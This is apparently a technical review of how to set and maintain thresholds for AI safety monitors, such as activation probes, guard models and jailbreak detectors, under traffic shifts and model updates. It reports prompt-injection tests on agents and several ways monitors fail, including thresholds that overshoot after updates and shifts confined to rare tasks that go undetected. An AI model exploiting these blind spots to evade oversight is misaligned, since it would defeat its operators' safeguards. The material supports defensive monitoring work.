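The same work shows how different a count of whole texts can be. If each position fired independently 10% of the time, 98.5% of 40-token texts would set off the probe at least once. In practice, it fired at least once in 78.4% of ordinary 40-token continuations, which suggests that the positions were not independent. When the researchers required three positions in a row to exceed the threshold, this fell to 31.5%. On 160-token mathematics answers from another model, a similar probe fired at least once in every text, whether or not the model had memorised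 it. An alarm based on a single position would have been useless there. (Each time a probe fired, the system altered the model's activations, which may have affected the later scores.)

### Agents that retry a task

An agent can attempt the same task more than once, and a probe can raise a false alarm on each attempt. In the AgentDojo test, Gao gave an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B ten attempts at each case. The monitor scored each attempt just after the agent received the planted instruction and before it acted. The calibration and test cases came from different user tasks.

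A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt in it set off the monitor, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did. Of the 82 test cases, 31 contained both kinds of attempt and counted towards both rates.

The monitor with the AUROC of 0.92 averaged the activations over the whole request. Gao's main probe used only the activations at the final token. The other two monitors used the visible text, either alone or together with the main probe.

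| Monitor | Caught at the 5% setting | False alarms at the 10% setting | Caught at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activations | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |
| Final-token activations | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 (18.7%) | 20 of 38 |
| Visible text | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20.0%) | 22 of 38 |
| Text and final-token activations | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20.0%) | 22 of 38 |

With thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm limit, the mean-activation monitor raised no false alarms but caught almost no unsafe cases. The other monitors caught more than half of the unsafe cases, but their false-alarm rates were nearly twice the limit. The text-only monitor was no better at staying within the limit than the monitors that used activations, so the thresholds' failure was not specific to probes.

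Gao calculated the 0.92 over individual attempts, whereas the detection counts are over cases, each with up to ten attempts. The other monitors each had an AUROC of about 0.80, also calculated over whole cases, so comparing 0.92 with 0.80 exaggerates how much better the mean-activation monitor ranked cases, if it ranked them better at all.

Gao warns that the test has too few unsafe cases. It is two short of the required minimum, but two more cases could not have changed the result much. With 0 detections in 38 independent cases, the exact 95% interval for the detection rate extends only to about 9%. Gao gives an interval of 10.6% to 29.3% for the false alarm rate, based on 14 false alarms in 75 cases, so the true rate could be only slightly above the budget.

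A more serious limit is that the overshoot seems to depend on the number of attempts. Gao repeated the analysis with one, three and five attempts per case, recalibrating the thresholds each time. The two monitors that included visible text then had false-alarm rates between 8.8% and 12.7% at the 10% setting, compared with 20% for ten attempts. It is unclear why ten attempts did worse, since recalibration should already account for the extra chances of an alarm. The numbers are also small, and the test covered only one layer of one model, one kind of attack and four tool environments, so Gao does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general.

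A second experiment, with an agent that used a web browser, produced no usable threshold. The probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but only 23 independent harmless tasks were available for calibration. Gao's high-confidence rule requires at least 29 for a 10% budget and 59 for a 5% budget. Without a threshold, the monitor could never raise an alarm, so its FPR was zero.

### Updates to the monitored model

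A probe's scores can also change when the operator updates the model, even if the traffic stays the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, March 2026) studied this with a classifier for toxic online comments. The classifier scored each comment's embedding, which was the model's activations at the last token, scaled to a length of 1.

The researchers added random noise to the embeddings instead of updating the model. Noise with a standard deviation between 0.02 and 0.028 in each dimension reduced the AUROC from at least 0.85 to about 0.50. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator watching only confidence could easily have missed the failure.

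The paper describes noise of 0.02 as turning the embedding by about 1°, but this appears to be a large underestimate. The smaller model's embeddings have 896 dimensions, so the noise has a typical length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6. Adding noise of that length to an embedding of length 1 turns the embedding by about 31°. A classifier's failure after a turn of that size is much less surprising.

Random noise is also a poor imitation of an update. It moves each comment's embedding in a different direction, whereas retraining a model probably moves similar comments in similar ways. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that the size of the drift in production is unknown. They also tried adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave the ranking almost intact, so it is hard to explain why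 they report an AUROC near chance at the largest shift. The study is a reason to check a classifier after an update, but it provides little evidence about how often real updates break one.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested activation probes after real changes to two small models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, caused a drop of that size in 43% of tests, and LoRA combined with quantisation did so in 54%.

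The damage depended on what the probe was trained to detect. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had a drop of this size in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resembled them. Detection rates could also fall much more than AUROC. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1% FPR fell by 11.7 percentage points. The detection figure is imprecise because each test had at most about 150 negative examples, and 1% of those is one or two prompts. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed how the information was represented without erasing it.

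Duan did not report what happened to the FPR at a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for 16 updates between publicly released models. They trained probes on the old model to detect harmful prompts, set a threshold for a 1% FPR, and left the probes and threshold unchanged after the update.

The first group contained seven of these updates, and the researchers also tested two of them on a second dataset. The FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine resulting tests. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. The probe also caught 79.1% of harmful prompts instead of 39.6%, because nearly all scores had gone up. The AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, and it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests across both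 groups.

Six of those seven updates replaced a base model with an instruction-tuned one, a bigger change than most operators would make to a running service. The second group is closer to ordinary maintenance. Eight of its nine updates started from an instruction-tuned model, and in six of them the FPR stayed between half and twice its old value. The two groups also differed in their data and prompt formatting, so the kind of update may not be the only reason for the second group's better result.

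Duan's probes lost much more ranking ability after fine-tuning than Shire and Kim's did after these released updates. One possible reason is that Duan trained each probe on fewer than 600 examples and used only the activations at the last token, while Shire and Kim used 3,200 prompts and averaged over tokens. The updates also differed, so neither study's results can be used to predict how a particular update will affect a particular probe.

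The threshold can also become too strict. When version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct replaced version 0.1, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.978 to 0.973. Fewer requests would have been wrongly blocked, so an operator who relied on user complaints might have mistaken the update for an improvement.

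## Detecting that the traffic has changed

An operator can detect a change in a safeguard's inputs without waiting for complaints, by using statistical tests that compare recent traffic with the calibration set. Many of these tests need no labels. They can show that the traffic is different, but not whether the threshold still keeps errors within budget.

### Comparing scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes two lists of scores, for example those of the calibration set and those of the latest requests. For every possible cut-off x, it calculates F(x), the share of scores in a list that are no higher than x. The KS statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two lists:

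D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

Two samples of the same traffic differ a little by chance, so the test raises an alarm only if D exceeds a critical value. For two samples of n scores each, the 5% critical value is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.19 for n = 100.

In the invented example of a filter for harmful requests, scores for harmless mathematics questions follow N(0,1) and scores for harmless stories follow N(1,1). If all the traffic switches from mathematics to stories, the true gap is 0.38. It occurs at a score of 0.5, with 69% of mathematics questions but only 31% of stories below it. This gap is twice the critical value, so 100 new scores are almost always enough to detect the switch.

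If only 10% of the traffic switches to stories, the gap shrinks to 0.038. The critical value doesn't drop that low until each sample contains about 2,500 scores, and even then the test would detect the shift only somewhat more than half the time.

Rare task types therefore need their own monitor. If the operator can separate stories from other requests, a KS test on stories alone measures the full gap of 0.38, which matches the critical value when each sample has about 25 stories. If stories make up 10% of traffic, 25 new ones arrive within about 250 requests, while the test on all traffic needs 2,500. For a task type that makes up 1% of traffic, the separate test needs about 2,500 requests and the test on all traffic needs about 250,000.

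The KS test is also weak at the top of the distribution, where safety thresholds usually lie. Suppose 4% of harmless requests move from ordinary scores to just above the threshold. The false positive rate rises from 1% to 5%, but D is only 0.04, and detecting that takes about 2,300 scores in each sample. Counting flags works much better here, because 500 harmless requests produce about 25 flags instead of 5.

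An operator cannot determine from either method why the scores rose, because more attacks and more false alarms can both raise D and the number of flags.

### Comparing embeddings

Two very different kinds of text can get the same scores, and a test on scores can't tell them apart. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents each text. It starts with a similarity measure for two embeddings x and y, usually

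k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

This similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones, where σ sets what counts as distant. The squared MMD is the average similarity between pairs of old texts, plus the average between pairs of new texts, minus twice the average between an old text and a new one. If pairs within each sample average 0.8 but mixed pairs average 0.3, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0. If the traffic hasn't changed, mixed pairs also average about 0.8 and the result is close to 0. To judge whether a value is too large to be due to chance, the operator repeatedly divides the same texts into "old" and "new" at random and recalculates the squared MMD each time.

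MMD can detect a change even when every score stays the same. But it can't show whether the change matters to the safeguard, since a new language or document format might move the embeddings far without changing any verdicts. It also needs a lot of computation for large samples, because the number of pairs it compares grows with the square of the sample size.

The operator can also train a classifier to tell old texts from new ones, using half of each sample for training and the other half for testing. If nothing has changed and the two samples are the same size, the classifier should get about 50% right. With 100 test texts, a classifier that is guessing has a less than 5% chance of getting 59 or more right.

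Such a classifier can also pick out the new texts that look least like the old ones. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) suggests labelling those texts first and checking how well the deployed model does on them, which is a sensible use of a small labelling budget. High classifier accuracy alone is weak evidence of harm, though. If every new prompt contained the current year, the classifier could separate old from new perfectly while the safeguard worked as well as before.

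Rabanser and colleagues compared these approaches on pictures of digits and everyday objects. Overall, the best approach was to run statistical tests on the outputs of a classifier already trained for the original task. This is some support for monitoring a safeguard's own scores, which the operator already has, although results on small images may not carry over to prompts.

All these tests compare whole samples, whereas the measures of unusualness that Feng and colleagues added to their guard model apply to one conversation at a time. Comparing samples can reveal a change even when no single text is unusual. In the invented example, one story that scores 1 is unremarkable because 16% of mathematics questions score higher, but an average of 1 across a hundred stories is strong evidence that the traffic has changed.

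### Repeated tests and a running bet

A monitor runs its test repeatedly, so false alarms add up, as they do when a filter checks every step of a long task. If an operator runs a 5% test on each day's traffic, at least one false alarm within a year is almost certain, even if the traffic never changes.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrate this with simulated coin flips in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They calculated a standard lower bound on the coin's chance of heads, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. When they checked the bound once per run, it was wrong in about 10% of runs. When they checked it repeatedly as more flips came in, the share of runs with at least one error soon rose well above 10%.

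One remedy is to divide the error budget among the tests. Giving test number i a budget of 0.05 × 6/(π²i²) keeps the total within 5% no matter how many tests there are. The first test gets 3% but the tenth gets only 0.03%, so later tests miss all but the most obvious shifts.

A test martingale avoids this by accumulating evidence in a single running total. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose she starts with $1. For each new score, the monitor calculates a p-value, which is the share of scores so far (including the new one) that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

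If the gambler expects scores to rise, she can choose a bet that multiplies her money by 1.5 − p. A very high score then earns her almost 50%, and a very low one costs her almost half her money. When nothing has changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so she can't expect to get richer, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of her ever having c dollars or more to 1/c. An operator who raises the alarm when the gambler reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often they check.

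If stories replace all the mathematics in the invented example, and the monitor has a large set of old scores, the gambler's money typically grows by about 23% per story and reaches $20 after about 15 stories. If only a tenth of the traffic switches to stories, she slowly loses money with this bet, because the swings on unchanged traffic cost her more than the stories earn. Even with the best smaller stake, she needs roughly 750 requests to reach $20. A separate monitor for stories would receive the 15 it needs within about 150 requests.

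In practice nobody knows the direction or size of a shift in advance, so these methods spread the money over several bets and move it between them. The guarantee covers only alarms raised when nothing has changed, so a martingale may well raise an alarm over a harmless shift.

### Four safety classifiers under five kinds of shift

Leong (2026) tested such monitors on safety classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and Leong has since revised it to correct several results.

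Each run fed a classifier 500 harmless prompts and then 300 prompts of a new kind. The new prompts were paraphrases of harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore), long texts with a harmful passage, published jailbreaks, or prompts with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier. A KS test compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with its first 100 or 200.

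To account for repeated testing, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest D in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of these values. In one related test, this gave an alarm level of 0.292 for windows of 100 scores, compared with 0.19 for a KS test run only once.

In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift and stayed silent on a matching stream with no shift. In the other 106 runs, it raised an alarm too early or also raised one on the unchanged stream, but none of these runs was a missed shift. The mean detection delay with the smaller window was 39.7 prompts.

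The delay depended on both the classifier and the kind of shift. In this table, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small classifiers that Leong fine-tuned on safety data, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are guard models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The delays are averages over both window sizes.

| Classifier | Delay, paraphrases | Delay, Singlish | Delay, jailbreaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
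| DeBERTa | 28 prompts | 32 | 24 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 8.0% |

These results come from a single author, and nobody appears to have replicated them. They also show only that the classifier's scores changed, not that it became less accurate. The streams began with harmless prompts and switched to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the monitor. For the long texts, the software cut off everything after 1,000 characters, which removed the entire harmful passage from two thirds of the examples.

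The result most relevant to task types comes from a test that used only harmless prompts. Leong calibrated the monitor for DeBERTa on prompts from one source, then ran it on a mixture that also included general chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The rate fell to 2.6% when Leong recalibrated the monitor on a representative sample of the mixture.

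Creative writing was the main cause of the alarms. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed these, treating their "harmless" labels as wrong. Scores on the remaining creative prompts still differed enough from scores on the other prompts to set off the monitor. If some of the removed prompts were harmless, the test understates the effect. In one sense the alarms were correct, because the mixture of prompts did differ from the calibration data. An operator who has just added creative writing to a service would want such an alarm once, but not every day afterwards.

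Leong's KS monitor was also poor at detecting shifts that affected only part of the traffic. In simulations with a window of 100 scores, it reached an 80% detection rate only when shifted prompts made up at least 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of small deviations, reached the same rate at 4%, though it took about 930 prompts. But its false-alarm rate approached 100% in one of two runs on the mixed traffic and barely changed in the other, and Leong makes no claim about how robust CUSUM is.

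A larger reference sample is a simpler improvement. When shifted prompts gradually rose to 30% of the traffic, a KS monitor with 100 reference scores detected the change in 4 of 10 streams. With 500 reference scores, it detected the change in all 10.

A version of the test martingale needed no separate tuning for each classifier and had a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. But for Llama Guard, when the share of shifted traffic rose gradually to 20%, the martingale detected only 13% of shifts, while the KS test detected 97%. The low false-alarm rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Leong drew the unchanged streams from the same 500 scores used as the reference.

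### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator who gets an alarm will want to know whether the safeguard has become less accurate. Labelling all the traffic would show this, but *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (2023) notes that doing so is too slow or expensive. Some methods therefore try to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) describes a method called average thresholded confidence, which estimates a model's accuracy on a new task without labeled data from that task. Suppose a model gets 80% of its mathematics questions right. The operator finds the uncertainty score that 80% of all its mathematics answers fall below. If 65% of its answers on the new task fall below the same score, its estimated accuracy on that task is 65%.

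The method can work without identifying which answers are wrong, as long as the number of wrong answers below the threshold equals the number of correct answers above it, so that the two kinds of mistake cancel out. They cancel on the mathematics questions by design. On a new task they cancel only if the threshold transfers, which is what the operator wanted to find out.

The estimate can be too low or too high, as earlier examples show. Good stories often have high uncertainty scores, so the method would count most of a competent writing model's stories as wrong. If a model is as confident on hard questions as on easy ones, the estimate stays at 80% no matter how many hard questions the model gets wrong.

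In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to monitors that use no labels. Such monitors can guarantee a false-alarm rate only by making an assumption about the deployed model's calibration that an operator can hardly check without labels. In one of their tests, they gradually added noise to images until a classifier's error rate passed the allowed limit, and the label-free monitor never raised an alarm.

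### A new rule for the same stories

No label-free method can detect concept shift. In the earlier example, a site's filter correctly flags 150 stories for graphic violence. If the site changes its rule to ban only help with committing violence, such flags become false alarms, even though users keep writing the same kinds of stories.

The scores and embeddings have the same distributions as before, so the KS statistic and MMD stay near zero, a classifier trained to separate old stories from new ones gets about half of them right, and the betting test shows no evidence of a change. The confidence-based estimate of accuracy also stays the same.

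This would be true of any other label-free test, because such a test can use only the texts and numbers computed from them. If those have the same distribution before and after the change, the test raises an alarm exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed. A test at the 5% significance level would flag the new rule 5% of the time, purely by chance, and more data or better embeddings wouldn't help.

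Here the operator at least knows about the change because they made it. The danger is greater when nobody decides on the change, such as when an innocent phrase becomes slang for a drug. But even a few labels can reveal changes that no amount of unlabelled traffic can. For example, a reviewer who labels ten of the flagged stories under the new rule will find ten false alarms.

### Tracking errors with a few labels

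Podkopaev and Ramdas use labels to test directly whether the error rate has risen by more than the operator is willing to tolerate. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Calculate an upper bound on the old error rate from a labelled sample.
2. Add the tolerated increase, such as 5 percentage points.
3. After each newly labelled case, update a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the total from step 2.

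The lower bound remains valid however often the operator checks it, so the chance of ever raising an alarm without a large enough increase in the error rate stays within a chosen limit, whatever form the shift takes. In one simulation, a sample of 1,000 labelled cases put the upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. If the measured rate were 10%, the upper bound would be about 12.5%, and with a tolerance of 5 points the alarm would go off once the lower bound passed about 17.5%.

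This kind of monitor ignores shifts that do no harm, and how large a change looks can be a poor guide to how much harm it does. When Podkopaev and Ramdas altered pictures of handwritten digits, shifting the digit to one side looked like the mildest change but was the only one that consistently hurt the classifier.

The monitor can be slow, however, because it tracks an average since deployment. Suppose a filter's false positive rate rises from 1% to 9.2% when stories replace mathematics, and the operator tolerates an increase of 5 points, to 6%. If the operator has already labelled 1,000 mathematics requests, the average doesn't pass 6% until another 1,560 or so stories have arrived, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. One solution is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any test detects a change. False alarms are then inevitable in the long run, but the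 operator can set the average gap between them. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method detects larger rises in error sooner on average.

Prinster and colleagues apply test martingales to labelled data, using a score that measures how far each prediction is from the true label. They tested the method on three tabular datasets with concept shift, meaning that the relation between inputs and labels changed. The martingales raised the alarm after an average of 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas at the same 1% false-alarm limit. When both methods only had to limit how often false alarms occurred, the gap was much smaller, with martingales taking 102 to 156 cases and the sequential test 111 to 193. The comparison also favours martingales because it included only harmful shifts, so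 their tendency to react to harmless ones did not affect the results.

To reduce those unnecessary alarms, WATCH runs a second martingale that tracks only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH starts reweighting the old cases to match the new inputs. If the main martingale then stays low, reweighting can handle the shift. If both rise, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old ones for reweighting to work. If only the main martingale rises, the likely cause is a concept shift. This diagnosis depends on the second martingale detecting any change in the inputs, and it could miss a change in a rare task type. Reweighting can also fail, as it did for three of the four safety classifiers when Leong tried a version of it.

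When human labels are scarce, Zhang and colleagues have a model label a large sample and use a few human labels to correct its bias. Suppose the model finds errors in 12% of the large sample. On 100 other answers, people find 15 errors and the model finds 10. Adding the 5-point difference to 12% gives a corrected estimate of 17%. This estimate is right on average even if the model labels poorly, but it is then less precise.

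They tested this on a small Qwen model that answered questions, with 1 human-labelled and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. The questions became harder from step 200, and the average error passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, a modest gain over step 530 when it used only the human labels. The default setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have made both delays longer. A better labelling model, GPT-4.1, helped more, and the alarm came at about step 450.

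For a safety filter, it also matters which cases people label. When harm is rare, reviewing the flagged requests is enough to track the false positive rate, because the number of harmless requests is close to the total. Missed harmful requests are much harder to find. In the invented creative-writing traffic, where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the filter misses 63 harmful requests among about 90,700 that it doesn't flag. A reviewer would have to read around 1,400 unflagged requests, on average, to find one. To notice a drop in the detection rate within a reasonable time, the operator would have to run the filter on requests already known to be harmful, written in the style of the new task.

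## Resetting the threshold with labelled examples from the new task

The most direct way to fix a threshold that fails on a new task is to label examples from that task and recalculate it. This works for every kind of shift, including concept shift, because reviewers label the examples under the current rule. Labelling takes time, and resetting the threshold often reduces detection too, because a threshold that stays within its false-alarm limit may catch far fewer attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found this with real users' prompts.

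### A new sample and a new quantile

The invented filter for harmful requests flags 1% of harmless mathematics questions but 9.2% of harmless stories. To bring stories back to 1%, the engineer would do the following:

1. Draw a random sample of recent creative-writing requests, both flagged and unflagged.
2. Have reviewers label them under the current rules, without showing them the filter's scores.
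3. Set aside some of the harmless requests for a later test.
4. Score the remaining harmless requests and put the threshold at their 99% quantile, with the correction from conformal risk control. Out of 1,000 harmless stories, nine may then score above it.
5. Count the false alarms among the requests set aside in step 3.

The new threshold should be close to 3.33, one point above the old one.

The labelled examples have to come from real traffic. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a jailbreak detector flagged 8.7% of synthetic harmless conversations but 90.9% of real ones at the same threshold.

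Real prompts from another service are better, but they can still give the wrong threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set thresholds for several monitors to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations. Resetting them to 1% on LMSYS let more harmful requests through. WildGuard missed 258 of 344 harmful requests, up from 177.

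The test in step 5 can catch large mistakes. On 100 harmless stories, the old threshold would raise about nine false alarms and a correct new one about one. But 100 stories are too few to tell an FPR of 1% from one of 2%. Tehabsim and colleagues set 1% thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on 500 others. The measured FPRs ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, or 2 to 10 flagged prompts, which is roughly the spread expected by chance.

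If the test fails and the engineer adjusts the threshold until it passes, the test cases have become calibration data, so she needs new cases for the next test.

### Budgets for missed harm

Step 4 uses only harmless examples, which is enough for a false-alarm budget. A missed-harm budget, which limits the share of harmful requests below the threshold, needs harmful examples. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)*, a paper on medical risk rules, points out that swapping the labels turns one problem into the other. To miss at most 5% of harmful requests, the engineer would put the threshold at the 5% quantile of the harmful examples' scores.

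The second problem is much harder in practice because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers have to read about 59,000 random requests to find 59 harmful ones, the minimum for a 5% limit with 95% confidence. Reading only high-scoring requests would be faster, but it would leave out the harmful ones the filter misses. If the engineer writes harmful requests herself, the limit holds only for requests like hers, and real attackers may write differently.

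More labels don't help if the filter ranks requests poorly. In the invented example, catching 95% of harmful creative-writing requests requires lowering the threshold to 0.36, which also flags 74% of harmless stories.

### The smallest sample that can support a threshold

Suppose an engineer has m harmless examples and puts the threshold at the highest of their scores, which is the strictest threshold the sample can support. Consider the score that a share α of all harmless requests exceed. The filter's true FPR is above α only if all m examples happened to score below that point. One example does so with probability 1−α, and m independent examples all do so with probability (1−α)^m. To keep this probability at or below δ, the engineer needs

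(1−α)^m ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1−α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1−α)

For 95% confidence (δ = 5%), the minimum is 29 harmless examples for a budget of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give this formula along with a rule for larger samples. (Their text accidentally swaps two of its examples. A 10% budget with δ = 5% needs 29 cases, and a 5% budget with δ = 10% needs 45.)

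For larger samples, the high-probability rule that Gao uses lets some examples score above the threshold. It allows c of the m examples to do so if the binomial probability that at most c of the m land in the top α of all harmless scores is at most δ.

The table applies the rule to the invented stories with a budget of 5% and 95% confidence. The last two columns give the median FPR across samples and the share of harmful requests that the filter catches at that FPR.

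| Harmless stories labelled | Allowed above the threshold | Median FPR | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 181 | 4 | 2.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 22% |
| Unlimited | 5% | 5.0% | 26% |

The formula therefore gives a minimum sample size, not a recommended one. With 59 stories, a single odd limerick can determine the threshold, and the filter typically catches less than half of what the budget allows.

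Gao's test on high-stakes inputs was close to this minimum. It had 69 harmless calibration cases, so the 5% threshold was set at the highest score among them. At that threshold, the combined monitor flagged 0.7% of harmless test cases and caught 64% of the high-stakes ones. At the 10% setting, it caught 74% and flagged 2.3% of the harmless cases, still well within the 5% limit. A larger calibration set might have justified using that lower threshold at the 5% setting.

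The plain 95% quantile is not an adequate substitute, because its true FPR exceeded 5% about half the time in a simulation by Tong and colleagues with about 500 harmless cases. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

For a system that abstains, only the questions it answers count towards the minimum number of labelled examples. Salem and colleagues use an exact binomial bound on the share of those answers that are wrong. If the limit on that share is 10% and the confidence level is 95%, a threshold passes when the system answers at least 29 calibration questions with no errors, or at least 46 with one error. They report that recalibrating in this way restored the guarantee after a change of prompt.

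### Examples that have already trained the filter

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the minimum of 59 applies only to harmless examples held out from training. Training on more examples may help the filter catch more harm, but those examples can't also count towards the 59. Tong and colleagues therefore use half of the harmless examples for training and the other half to set the threshold.

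When the same examples are used to calculate a detector's score and to set its threshold, a small sample can push the false positive rate far above its target. Li and He (2026), in *SAC-Copula*, used unwatermarked samples for both purposes in a detector for watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals that a model leaves in its text. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the actual rate was 28.9% with 50 samples, 13.0% with 100, 5.1% with 200 and 0.5% with 500.

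If the 50 samples had been used only to set the threshold, on average about 2% of new texts would have scored above the highest of them. Most of the 28.9% therefore probably comes from fitting the score to the same few texts.

The source of the samples mattered too. A threshold set to flag 1% of Wikipedia text flagged 6.5% of the model's own unwatermarked answers to everyday questions.

### Harmful requests in the "harmless" sample

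Operators sometimes skip the labelling and treat ordinary traffic as harmless because harm is rare. But even a few harmful requests can push the threshold too high, because they tend to get high scores and only the highest scores determine the threshold. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 story requests assumed to be harmless are actually harmful and have the five highest scores. A 1% budget allows nine requests above the threshold, so only four of them can be harmless, and the FPR is about 0.5%. Half the budget goes unused, and the filter misses more harm than necessary.

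Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that the FPR stays within budget if harmful cases hidden in the reference data usually score high enough. If the filter recognises these cases so poorly that they tend to score lower than harmless ones, the threshold drops and the FPR can exceed the budget.

Several remedies were tested on image data, where the task was to flag pictures from outside a known collection. The table shows averages over six datasets, with hidden outliers making up 5% of the calibration pictures and a budget of 1%.

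| Calibration set | Realised FPR | Detection, relative to the untouched sample |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Top 5% of scores deleted without labelling | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Top 50 scores labelled and outliers removed | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| 50 random cases labelled, the rest discarded | 0% | 0 |
| All outliers removed | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Deleting the top scores also removes high-scoring harmless cases, so the threshold ends up too low. Its detection rate is high only because it exceeds the false positive limit. Fifty random labelled cases are too few to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring cases instead recovers most of the lost detection and keeps the false positive rate within the limit.

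The proof for this method requires at most α(n+1) labels, so using 50 labels with a 1% budget takes at least about 5,000 calibration cases. In the experiments, the method also worked with more labels than that. Bashari and colleagues did not test it on text, but labelling the top scores is a precaution that takes little work for a safety filter too.

Creative writing examples are harder to review because reviewers often disagree about the top-scoring stories. Removing every gruesome story from the examples "to be safe" is the same mistake as deleting the top scores without looking at them. It lowers the threshold, so the filter flags more of the legitimate crime fiction that users keep writing.

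### Language models as labellers

An operator may use a language model to label the sample. The effect of the model's errors depends on whether they are related to the filter's scores. If the model labels a random 3% of harmless stories as harmful, the threshold hardly moves. But the same knives and poisonings that raise the filter's scores may also lead the model to mislabel stories. In the worst case, it mislabels the 3% of harmless stories with the highest scores, which removes them from the stories used to set the threshold. A threshold set for a 1% FPR on the rest then gives a true FPR of about 4%, because it flags all of the mislabelled stories and 1% of the others.

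Salem and colleagues report that their method's performance declines gradually as label noise increases. That result may not hold if the labelling model shares the filter's biases. A person should therefore check the model's labels for the highest-scoring cases, including those the model removed from the harmless sample.

### Reviews of flagged cases only

Many services have people review only the requests that the filter flagged. The harmless ones among them are false alarms, and using only these as the new calibration set makes the threshold too high. In the invented example, the filter had flagged 9.2% of harmless stories. The 99% quantile of those stories' scores is about 4.1, and a threshold set there still flags 1% of them. The FPR on all harmless stories drops to 0.09%, and the filter catches only 1.7% of harmful requests.

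The engineer can still use the reviews if she calculates the false-alarm rate over all harmless stories. One per cent of all harmless stories is about 11% of the flagged harmless ones, so she should set the threshold at the score that 11% of the false alarms exceed, which is 3.33 as before. She can use the reviews only to work out how far to raise the threshold, because every flagged request scored above the old one.

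### Repeated prompts

The minimum-sample formula assumes the examples are independent. If an agent attempts each of six tasks ten times, the engineer has 60 scores, which would be enough for a 5% budget if they were independent. But if all ten attempts at a task get nearly the same score, she effectively has six examples. The chance that the true FPR exceeds 5% is then 0.95⁶, or 74%, instead of the intended 5%.

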